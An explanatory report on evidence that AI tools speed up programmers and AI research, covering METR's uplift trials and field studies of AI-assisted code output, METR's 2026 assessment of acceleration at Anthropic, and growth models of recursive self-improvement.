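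The optimists have less evidence for recursion itself, though Wen's survey found some limited successes. In *MetaRSI / RSI2*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a system that can change its training data, its scaffold and its weights, and can revise its own rules for choosing among these changes. They say its capability compounds across rounds. Chen, Zhu and Zheng's standard for such a claim is repeated swap tests in which the improver's gains keep growing. Tan's team tested the system on coding and science questions with checkable answers. They also surveyed 45 recent self-improving systems and found that 69% likewise worked towards targets that a machine can check automatically. The team argues that such results show ability on those benchmarks rather than general ability.

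## Do AI tools make programmers and researchers faster?

People still do most AI research, with AI as an assistant, so a model that can't finish a project alone may speed up progress by making its users faster. Uplift is the time a person needs for a piece of work without AI, divided by the time needed with it. Someone who finishes a nine-hour job in six hours with AI has an uplift of 1.5, and an uplift below 1 means AI slowed the person down. Most of the evidence concerns programmers, whose projects have a dated record of every change.

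### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. Each worked on an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and help to write, and had done so for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The programmers listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they chose their own tools, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

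The coin flip matters because programmers normally choose when to use AI. If they used it mostly on easy tasks, it would seem to save more time than it does. The programmers also listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one task into several.

The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), an uplift of about 0.84. The programmers had expected a 24% cut in their time, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. After reading a detailed description of the study, economics experts predicted a 39% cut and machine learning experts predicted 38%.

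Screen recordings suggest where the extra time went. With AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them, and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and they said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

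The trial had only sixteen participants, and its result describes experts working in old, complicated code with the tools of early 2025. Becker's team warned that AI might well speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that better models could reverse the result. Still, the gap of about 40 percentage points between what the programmers believed and what the trial measured is a good reason to distrust self-reports. The programmers could roughly tell long tasks from short ones, as their predictions of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, but they misjudged how AI affected their speed.

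### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI, an uplift of about 1.2, and the new ones took 4% less. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new group, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

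METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because programmers had become reluctant to work without AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held some tasks back. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI cuts four of them to half an hour and makes no difference to the other six. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 14 with it, an uplift of about 1.4. If the programmer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the measured uplift is 1.

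METR's new data had other problems. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also put people off. One programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Some who used agents worked on something else while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than its 2025 trial had shown, but considers its new data very weak evidence of how much.

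Trials that compare work with and without AI will get harder to run as AI improves, because more people will refuse to work without it and doing so will slow them down more. METR has considered shorter, better-paid experiments and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, but then even more people might refuse to take part.

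### From more code to finished products

Field studies avoid the problem of refusal by using records of people's normal work, though those people choose when to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which a colleague usually reviews before it is merged.

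The company met its target in the tenth month. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, He's team compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level.

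The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Their output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had doubled after nine months of use. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code projects begun since 2022. In older projects the increase was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's 2025 result. The company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

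A pull request isn't a finished product, though. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first completes lines as the developer types, the second edits code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. The researchers matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table shows the estimates for developers who had adopted all three kinds of tool.

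| Measure | Output compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Separate projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 times |

A hypothetical example shows how a large gain in code can lead to a much smaller gain in releases. Suppose a release takes a team 100 hours: 30 writing code, 20 reviewing it, 20 testing, and 30 deciding what to build and preparing the release. AI cuts the writing to 3 hours but produces five times as much code per release, so reviewing takes 30 hours instead of 20. The release now takes 83 hours, so in the same time the team can produce about six times as much code but only about 20% more releases. Even if writing the code took no time, the release would still take 80 hours.

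Demirer and colleagues explain their results in the same way. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra code is useless without matching human work.

Their figure for releases may understate the benefit, because a release with twice as many features still counts as one. It also comes from a much smaller sample, since most developers had published no releases before adopting AI. The figures for code may exaggerate the benefit, because they average each person's percentage gain. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%.

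Evidence from users also suggests that the final gains are small. The researchers found more new apps in the main app stores, but total use of new apps in the apps' first three months had not risen. The new apps may be worse, or users may need longer to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code that AI companies use for research.

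### What people say about their own speed

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. When asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI, workers gave a median answer of 3 times. They also answered three questions about value, including how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

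The typical respondent thought that AI had made their work worth 1.3 times as much in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have been more realistic because they knew about the 2025 trial, or they may have overcorrected. Seven people gave a figure of at least 10 times on two or more of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people who got a cold email from METR responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI.

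Employees of AI companies report larger gains. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated a median gain of 2x from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and an average gain of 4x from the later Claude Mythos. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast.

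METR treated these polls as very weak evidence when preparing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because people had answered with little effort and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the whole company. It put the company's acceleration at only about 2 times. In an earlier review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Todd adds that the heaviest users of AI are the most likely to respond. He cites an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that the true gain in labour productivity was around 1.6 times when staff reported 4 times.

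Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies an uplift above 2x from coding agents alone, if each line is as good and concise as before. He says others at METR disagree.

The assumption about lines of code is doubtful. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers produced 47% more code for each hour of predicted work when they could use AI, and the seventeenfold increase in code that Demirer reported came with only 30% more releases. A reader of Kwa's post also objected that although AI lets a team test more product ideas, the team still finds good ones about as often as before.

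### Three traps in measuring uplift

People use AI for work they would otherwise not have done. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. She spends her other 36 hours on ordinary work. The whole week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so AI appears to have made her 3.9 times as fast. But without AI, she would have skipped the website and spent those four hours on research. If the website is worth no more than four hours of research, AI has added nothing to the value of her week. Some of the tasks that AI makes much faster are very valuable, but measuring the time saved doesn't show which ones.

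Estimates can also be too high because people use AI on the tasks that suit it best and then measure it on those tasks. METR (2026) estimated how much time seven of its staff saved by using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. The estimated speedup on the work they gave to the agent ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as an upper bound on their true speedup. If a researcher hands over eight hours of a 40-hour week and the agent cuts those eight hours to one, the researcher is 8 times faster on that work but only 1.2 times faster over the week. In the second METR trial, the choice of tasks lowered the measured speedup instead, because programmers kept the tasks best suited to AI out of the experiment.

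The third trap is that AI can shift work from its user to their colleagues. Suppose a programmer writes a change in four hours and a colleague reviews it in one. With AI, the programmer writes it in one hour, but the review takes two because the change is longer and its author understands it less well. The programmer's uplift is 4, but the pair's total time falls from five hours to three, an uplift of about 1.7.

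At the company that He's team studied, the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mostly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which suggests that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but this measure could miss slower damage, such as code that nobody on the team understands.

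AI-assisted code may also get less human review in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it.

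### How large is the uplift in late 2026?

For experienced programmers, the evidence up to April 2026 fits an uplift of about 1.2 to 2 times across all their work. The lower figure comes from returning programmers in the second METR trial, which probably understates the gain. He's main estimate, 1.46, is near the middle of the range, but it comes from a company where conditions were unusually favourable. The upper figure is the highest median for value in METR's survey, and surveys tend to overstate gains.

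The trials and field studies ended before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released, so the speedup from AI tools has probably grown since. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is that programmers and researchers who use AI heavily work 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as they would without it, and 3 times as fast is possible at the leading AI companies. People who work mostly in old code, or whose research involves little programming, probably gain less.

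AI very likely now speeds up most people who use it heavily. Programmers' refusal to work without it is weaker evidence of this than it seems, since some of those in the 2025 trial said that AI made work easier rather than faster. It is very unlikely that AI makes researchers 12 times as fast across their whole job. Epoch AI asked language models to estimate how long the work of 41 leading contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken without AI. By these estimates, the contributors did more than 24 hours' worth of work, or three times an eight-hour day, on only 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, although the contributors may also have done work that the public record doesn't show.

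We can't tell from the evidence whether the uplift is closer to 1.5 or 2.5, and the difference matters a great deal for forecasts. A year's work takes eight months at an uplift of 1.5 and less than five at 2.5.

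## Is AI progress speeding up because of AI?

Even if AI makes a company's researchers twice as fast, the company's models may not improve twice as fast, because progress also comes from computing power, data and staff. Measuring how much AI speeds up a whole company requires data that AI companies normally keep secret. In 2026 Anthropic let METR see a large part of its data, and METR's assessment of 5 November is the best public evidence of this speed-up. It relies heavily on an index of what models can do.

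### What a capabilities index measures

No single benchmark can track progress over several years. A test that was hard in 2023 is too easy for the models of 2026, and the models of 2023 would score close to zero on a test that is hard now. A capabilities index such as Epoch AI's ECI avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks.

The ECI assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's ability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

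share of answers correct = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−α(C − D)</sup>)

α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. If α is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty gets 50% of the answers right, a model 10 points higher gets 73%, and a model 20 points higher gets 88%. A program looks for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known results. Two models from different years can be compared without taking the same test, as long as the models released between them link the tests.

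The scale's zero point and the size of a point are arbitrary, as in Celsius, so a model at 150 isn't 20% better than a model at 125. The ratio between two growth rates is meaningful if a point represents the same amount of progress throughout the scale, but that assumption is hard to check.

The index also gets less accurate when the tests become too easy for the models. With the same α, a model 40 points above a benchmark's difficulty scores 98.2% and a model 50 points above it scores 99.3%. A few badly written questions could hide that difference, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

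To find out whether progress has sped up, an analyst plots the scores of a company's best models against time and fits a line with one bend in it:

score = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − t<sub>0</sub>)

Here t is the date and t<sub>0</sub> is the date of the bend. The score rises at rate b before the bend and at rate b + c after it, so the acceleration is (b + c)/b. If the score rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the following year, the acceleration is 1.9.

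Small errors matter a lot over such a short period. If the newest model's score in this example is 3 points too high, the later rate is 16 points a year and the acceleration is 1.6, and if the score is 3 points too low, the acceleration is 2.2. The date of the bend matters too, because someone who looks at the data and puts the bend where the line seems to steepen will tend to find an acceleration even in a series that rises steadily with some random scatter.

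### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data they saw, which included:

- scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, for models it had not released, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them
- past improvements in the efficiency of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it learns from rewards
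- the computing power used for training in each area
- headcount, and which staff Anthropic credited with which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys
- internal documents about research that AI had done on its own

METR also interviewed about 15 key employees on a wide range of topics. The two organisations had agreed the topics beforehand and left out the most sensitive. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with the investigators throughout, and METR believes these two know more than anyone else about measuring acceleration at the company. Their help probably improved the work, but it may also have led METR to interpret the data as Anthropic does.

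The main result is that AECI scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on everything it saw, METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project shared this judgement.

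The estimate depends partly on models that the public can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes data from newer, unreleased models, as Infobae explains.

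METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power did grow, but it would have had to grow faster than before to explain the change. If a company triples its training compute every year, the tripling contributes equally to progress before and after the acceleration.

This also explains why a doubling was surprising. Suppose compute growth normally supplies half of a company's progress and research the other half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, research has to contribute three times as much as before to double the total, since 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Tripling its contribution would take more than three times the effort, because research usually gets harder as the easier discoveries run out. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they could still be wrong, but they didn't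 set out to confirm what they already believed.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next 12 months. It found no evidence of serious ones in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail, so it has little confidence in this conclusion.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

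METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. To work out what this implies, start with the excess over the old pace:

1. The index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, so the excess is 0.9.
2. AI's share of the excess is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.
3. Everything else contributes 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

If the effects add, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, and the other causes alone to about 1.2 times. If they multiply, AI's factor is 1.9<sup>0.8</sup>, also about 1.7.

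A slightly different calculation compares Anthropic with an imaginary Anthropic that has no AI help today. In the adding version, the imaginary company would advance at 1.18 times the old rate, so the real one is advancing 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast. This ratio is closer to what "AI research acceleration" means, but it leaves out any help researchers were already getting from AI before October 2025, because that help is part of the old rate.

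The table shows how much the answer depends on METR's two uncertain numbers. Each result is the pace that AI alone would produce relative to the old pace, assuming the contributions to the acceleration add. The first column of results uses 50% because METR also says, more cautiously, that AI is likely responsible for a majority of the acceleration.

| Total acceleration | AI's share 50% | AI's share 80% |
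|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The two numbers also refer to different periods, since 1.9 is an average over a year and 80% is METR's estimate for October 2026. METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If so, AI's average contribution over the year was smaller than 0.72.

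METR reached its estimate partly by eliminating other causes. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it has lasted so long. This argument works well for a single breakthrough, whose benefits a company would soon use up, but less well for hiring, because new employees keep working after the month they join. METR had the headcount figures and may have a good answer, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version.

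The large gains that employees report are consistent with the index, though METR found those gains hard to interpret. Employees also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and makes few contributions entirely on its own. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's report as finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. Human researchers with faster tools could therefore account for most of the 0.72.

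### What METR could not publish

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement let METR disclose the removal and which conclusions depended on the removed evidence. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal, as METR concedes. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

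McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. The roadmap concern is plausible, because a list of the changes that doubled a company's pace would be valuable to its rivals. But outsiders can't tell whether the redactions also hide weak points in the case.

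Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but the companies it studies give it access and free use of their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic also chose METR for this assessment. Experts consider such choices a threat to evaluators' independence, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. But METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's claims more than once, and this assessment contradicted what the company had said about itself in August.

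Even with all the evidence, METR's estimate would cover only part of AI progress. AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, which are the tasks AI companies can most easily train their models to do. Scores on such tasks can overstate practical value. In one of the studies in METR's *Notes*, recent agents' bug fixes passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, but the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast at checkable work and no faster at choosing research questions, a single figure of 1.9 for "capabilities" is too high.

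METR also warns that Anthropic may have grown unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make the later pace look fast. In the earlier example, the company went from 10 points a year to 19. If a normal pace would have been 13 points a year, the later pace is only about 1.5 times normal. Errors in old scores can have the same effect. If the index rates the models of late 2025 too low, perhaps because nobody ran them with good tools or enough money, the line is too flat before the bend and too steep after it.

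Other considerations suggest METR's estimate is too low. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and a straight line fitted to a whole year smooths out that rise. Growth in AECI has also sometimes understated the growth in models' effects outside the laboratory. METR doesn't say which set of errors is likely to be larger.

### A faster rate or one large jump?

Epoch AI's index for publicly released models differs from Anthropic's internal one. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. The trend since 2024 is 14 to 15 points a year, so the public frontier has sped up only slightly, if at all.

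Both indices could be right, because Epoch AI's tracks the best public model from any company, while METR's tracks a single company. Suppose the public frontier rises by 15 points a year throughout. If Anthropic first gains only 10 points a year and falls behind, then closes a 4-point gap in the year after October 2025, its pace rises from 10 points a year to 19 while the frontier's pace stays the same.

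Delays in releasing models also flatten the trend in public scores. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. If companies now wait longer before releasing their best models, public scores will lag further behind internal ones, and an acceleration would show up late. METR's access to unreleased models avoids this problem for Anthropic, but nobody has published similar data for the other companies.

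The Mythos model had already prompted an argument about this question. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* analysed how far the model had jumped ahead of the index's trend. Anthropic attributed the jump to human work but gave no details. Todd warned that Mythos was one data point and that the jump might reflect a one-off increase in computing power.

A one-time jump in the index can look the same as a faster rate of progress for a while. Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year, plus a single jump of 9 points when Mythos arrives. It gains 19 points between October 2025 and October 2026, the same as if the rate had risen to 19 points a year. By October 2027, it would be 29 points above its October 2025 level with the one-time jump, but 38 points above it with the faster rate.

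Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a jump at Mythos with no other change. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out. They do count against it, since the line stays steep when METR includes them. But the evidence after Mythos comes mainly from three models that Anthropic finished training within about four months, and they presumably share much of their data and methods. Two jumps are harder to rule out than one, and a few more models in 2027 would make it much clearer whether progress has jumped or the trend itself has become steeper.

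Critics also point out that AI progress has sped up before without help from AI. Epoch AI found that its index began growing nearly twice as fast in 2024. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, Popst argues that this speedup came at least 18 months before coding tools gave researchers much help. He suspects it came from companies scaling up methods that had started from a very low base but are expensive to scale, which would make the speedup temporary.

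A shift of computing power to reinforcement learning is a likely explanation for the recent speedup. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that METR's time horizons are growing about 10 times a year, compared with about 3 times a year before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold by moving another 9% to it. Once the share is 50%, the company can only double the amount without buying more computers.

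This is a good explanation for 2024, but it doesn't easily explain METR's result. METR's baseline rate starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the earlier acceleration, and Anthropic's 1.9 comes on top of it. METR also had figures for training compute in each area and ruled out faster scaling as the cause. But 2024 shows that a company's pace can change for reasons nobody identified at the time, so there is reason to doubt any estimate of AI's share made by elimination.

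Revenue growth is another common sign of acceleration, and it can mislead much as an index can. Todd reported that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3 to 4 times a year all along, and Anthropic 10 times. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it every year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold every year, their total grows 3.6 times in the first year, 4.8 in the second and 6.7 in the third, even though neither company has sped up.

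### What Anthropic has said about its own acceleration

Anthropic's estimates of its own acceleration rose steadily during 2026. Its February risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence didn't establish it. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

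In its next report, in August, Anthropic kept the risk from automated research at "low". It was less sure of that rating because its best tests based on individual tasks had become too easy for its models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company said AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but it did not believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

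METR checked that claim with access to a private version of Anthropic's report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it said the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, the doubling of the pace of progress described at the start of this report. According to KSL, METR wrote that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

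Part of this dispute may come from comparing different things. Anthropic's August statement compares its research with the same research done without AI, while the first part of the threshold compares its overall progress with the past. With METR's central numbers, Anthropic is advancing 1.9 times as fast as it used to, but only about 1.6 times as fast as it would without AI. On those numbers, the August claim could still be true in October, although the company would have nearly met that part of its threshold.

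| Date (2026) | Anthropic's statement or METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| August | Risk report: AI makes research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 |
| September | Opus 5.5 system card: acceleration of at least 1.5 |
| After September | Haiku 5.5 system card: acceleration of 1.7 |
| 5 November | METR: 1.9 on the index, about 2 overall |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card: this model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
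| 10 November | Amended prospectus: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The three rising figures in the table come from much the same index with newer models added, so they are not independent measurements, and an error in the index would affect all of them.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements can both be true, though they look contradictory. In the system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic assessed one model. In the prospectus, written for potential investors, it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. An expected doubling is enough to meet the threshold, so Anthropic has not claimed that any current model doubled its pace.

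This statement was in a prospectus. Tech Trenches, which is generally sceptical of the company, notes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which gives the claim more weight than one in a blog post. But companies tend to list every conceivable danger in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, and investors may take a warning about rapid progress as good news.

In an essay of 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI can't yet build its own successor but may be able to in the near future. He also announced that after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait two weeks before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that only Anthropic can check whether it keeps this rule, and that Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is exempt.

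### Counting the work that Claude does

Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude carries out the work while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the result depends on how well a model can judge whether it or a person was in charge. Critics now quote the figure against the company, including Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, another of Mowshowitz's newsletters.

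The 26% is a share of the work, so converting it into a speedup takes further assumptions. If that 26% takes no human time, and people spend all the time they save on the other 74%, the whole job takes 74% as long, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also makes people 1.5 times as fast at the other 74%, the whole job is about twice as fast. These estimates cover only the researchers' labour, so the company's overall progress would probably speed up by less. The gain would be smaller still if Claude leads mainly on work that nobody would otherwise have done.

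The share of code written by AI is even harder to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. That is a big change in how its programmers work, but the share counts lines, and a model may write long, simple code while people write the short parts that decide whether a training run succeeds. The share also can't pass 100%, so it will soon level off even if AI keeps speeding up the work.

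### Google and OpenAI

No outside investigator has made a similar estimate for Google or OpenAI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has reported that AI generates half of the new code at Google. This is compatible with Naam's estimate that Google's agents are reliable only on very short research tasks, because programmers can get a lot of code from many short requests.

OpenAI's "High" rating of Astra 6.2 for self-improvement concerns how much the model helps each researcher, so it doesn't show how fast the company as a whole is progressing. OpenAI also says it is making strong progress towards its goal of an AI researcher by March 2028, but that statement doesn't include a figure for the current pace.

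OpenAI released more useful data for this question in November 2026. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #196*, the company showed how the perplexity of its models in pretraining had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same, and proposed the measure as a way of pacing AI development. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

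Unlike a capabilities index, perplexity doesn't require new questions when models improve, and a company can't easily improve it by training on one kind of task. But it covers only pretraining, so it misses gains from reinforcement learning and better tools. Companies' numbers would also be comparable only if they tested their models on the same text and none of the models had seen it in training. If several companies published such a series for the same text, outsiders could look for a bend in late 2025 without relying on Anthropic's index.

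## Could the speed-up feed on itself?

METR's assessment suggests that AI is helping Anthropic improve its models about twice as fast as before. Better models should help even more, so the pace might keep rising, as Good predicted in 1965. But it might also settle at about twice the old rate, or fall back as the easier improvements run out.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of the job gets faster. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

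1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can help with 80 of them. If AI makes that part ten times as fast, the 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay the same, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times as fast as before. If AI makes that part a hundred times as fast, the project takes 20.8 days, which is still only about 4.8 times as fast. However fast the AI is, the project can't take less than 20 days, because AI doesn't speed up the rest of the work.

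Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two members of Kirgis's team, apply the law to AI research in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. If many bottlenecks are hard to remove, they argue, making the parts that suit AI a hundred times faster would speed up overall progress only a little. They add that nobody may notice a bottleneck until it starts to slow progress. The need for energy infrastructure, for example, became clear only after companies had begun investing hundreds of billions of dollars in data centres.

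In the law, the share p is fixed, but p grows as AI learns to do more kinds of work. If AI could help with 95 of the 100 days and were still only ten times as fast, the project would take 14.5 days, a speed-up of 6.9. So giving AI new kinds of work can help more than making it faster at the old ones.

The law also assumes that the mix of work never changes. A reader of Kwa's post pointed out that if researchers once spent half their time on code, and each piece of code always needs the same amount of other work, faster coding can at most double their output of code. Anthropic's output of code per person rose eightfold, so either its staff moved to work that needs more code, or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa calculates that if other work is a poor substitute for code, coding must have become at least 23 times as fast.

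### A growth model of research

For a long series of improvements, economists use a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a company needs only half as much computing power to train a model to the same level:

growth rate of A = R<sup>λ</sup> / A<sup>β</sup>

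R is research effort, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress. β measures how quickly research gets harder as efficiency rises. The ratio λ/β, usually called r, is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of effort.

Suppose that λ is 1, that AI does all the research, and that the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

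1. The doubling uses up some of the easier ideas, so the next one takes more work. It takes 1.78 times as much if r is 1.2, and 2.69 times as much if r is 0.7.
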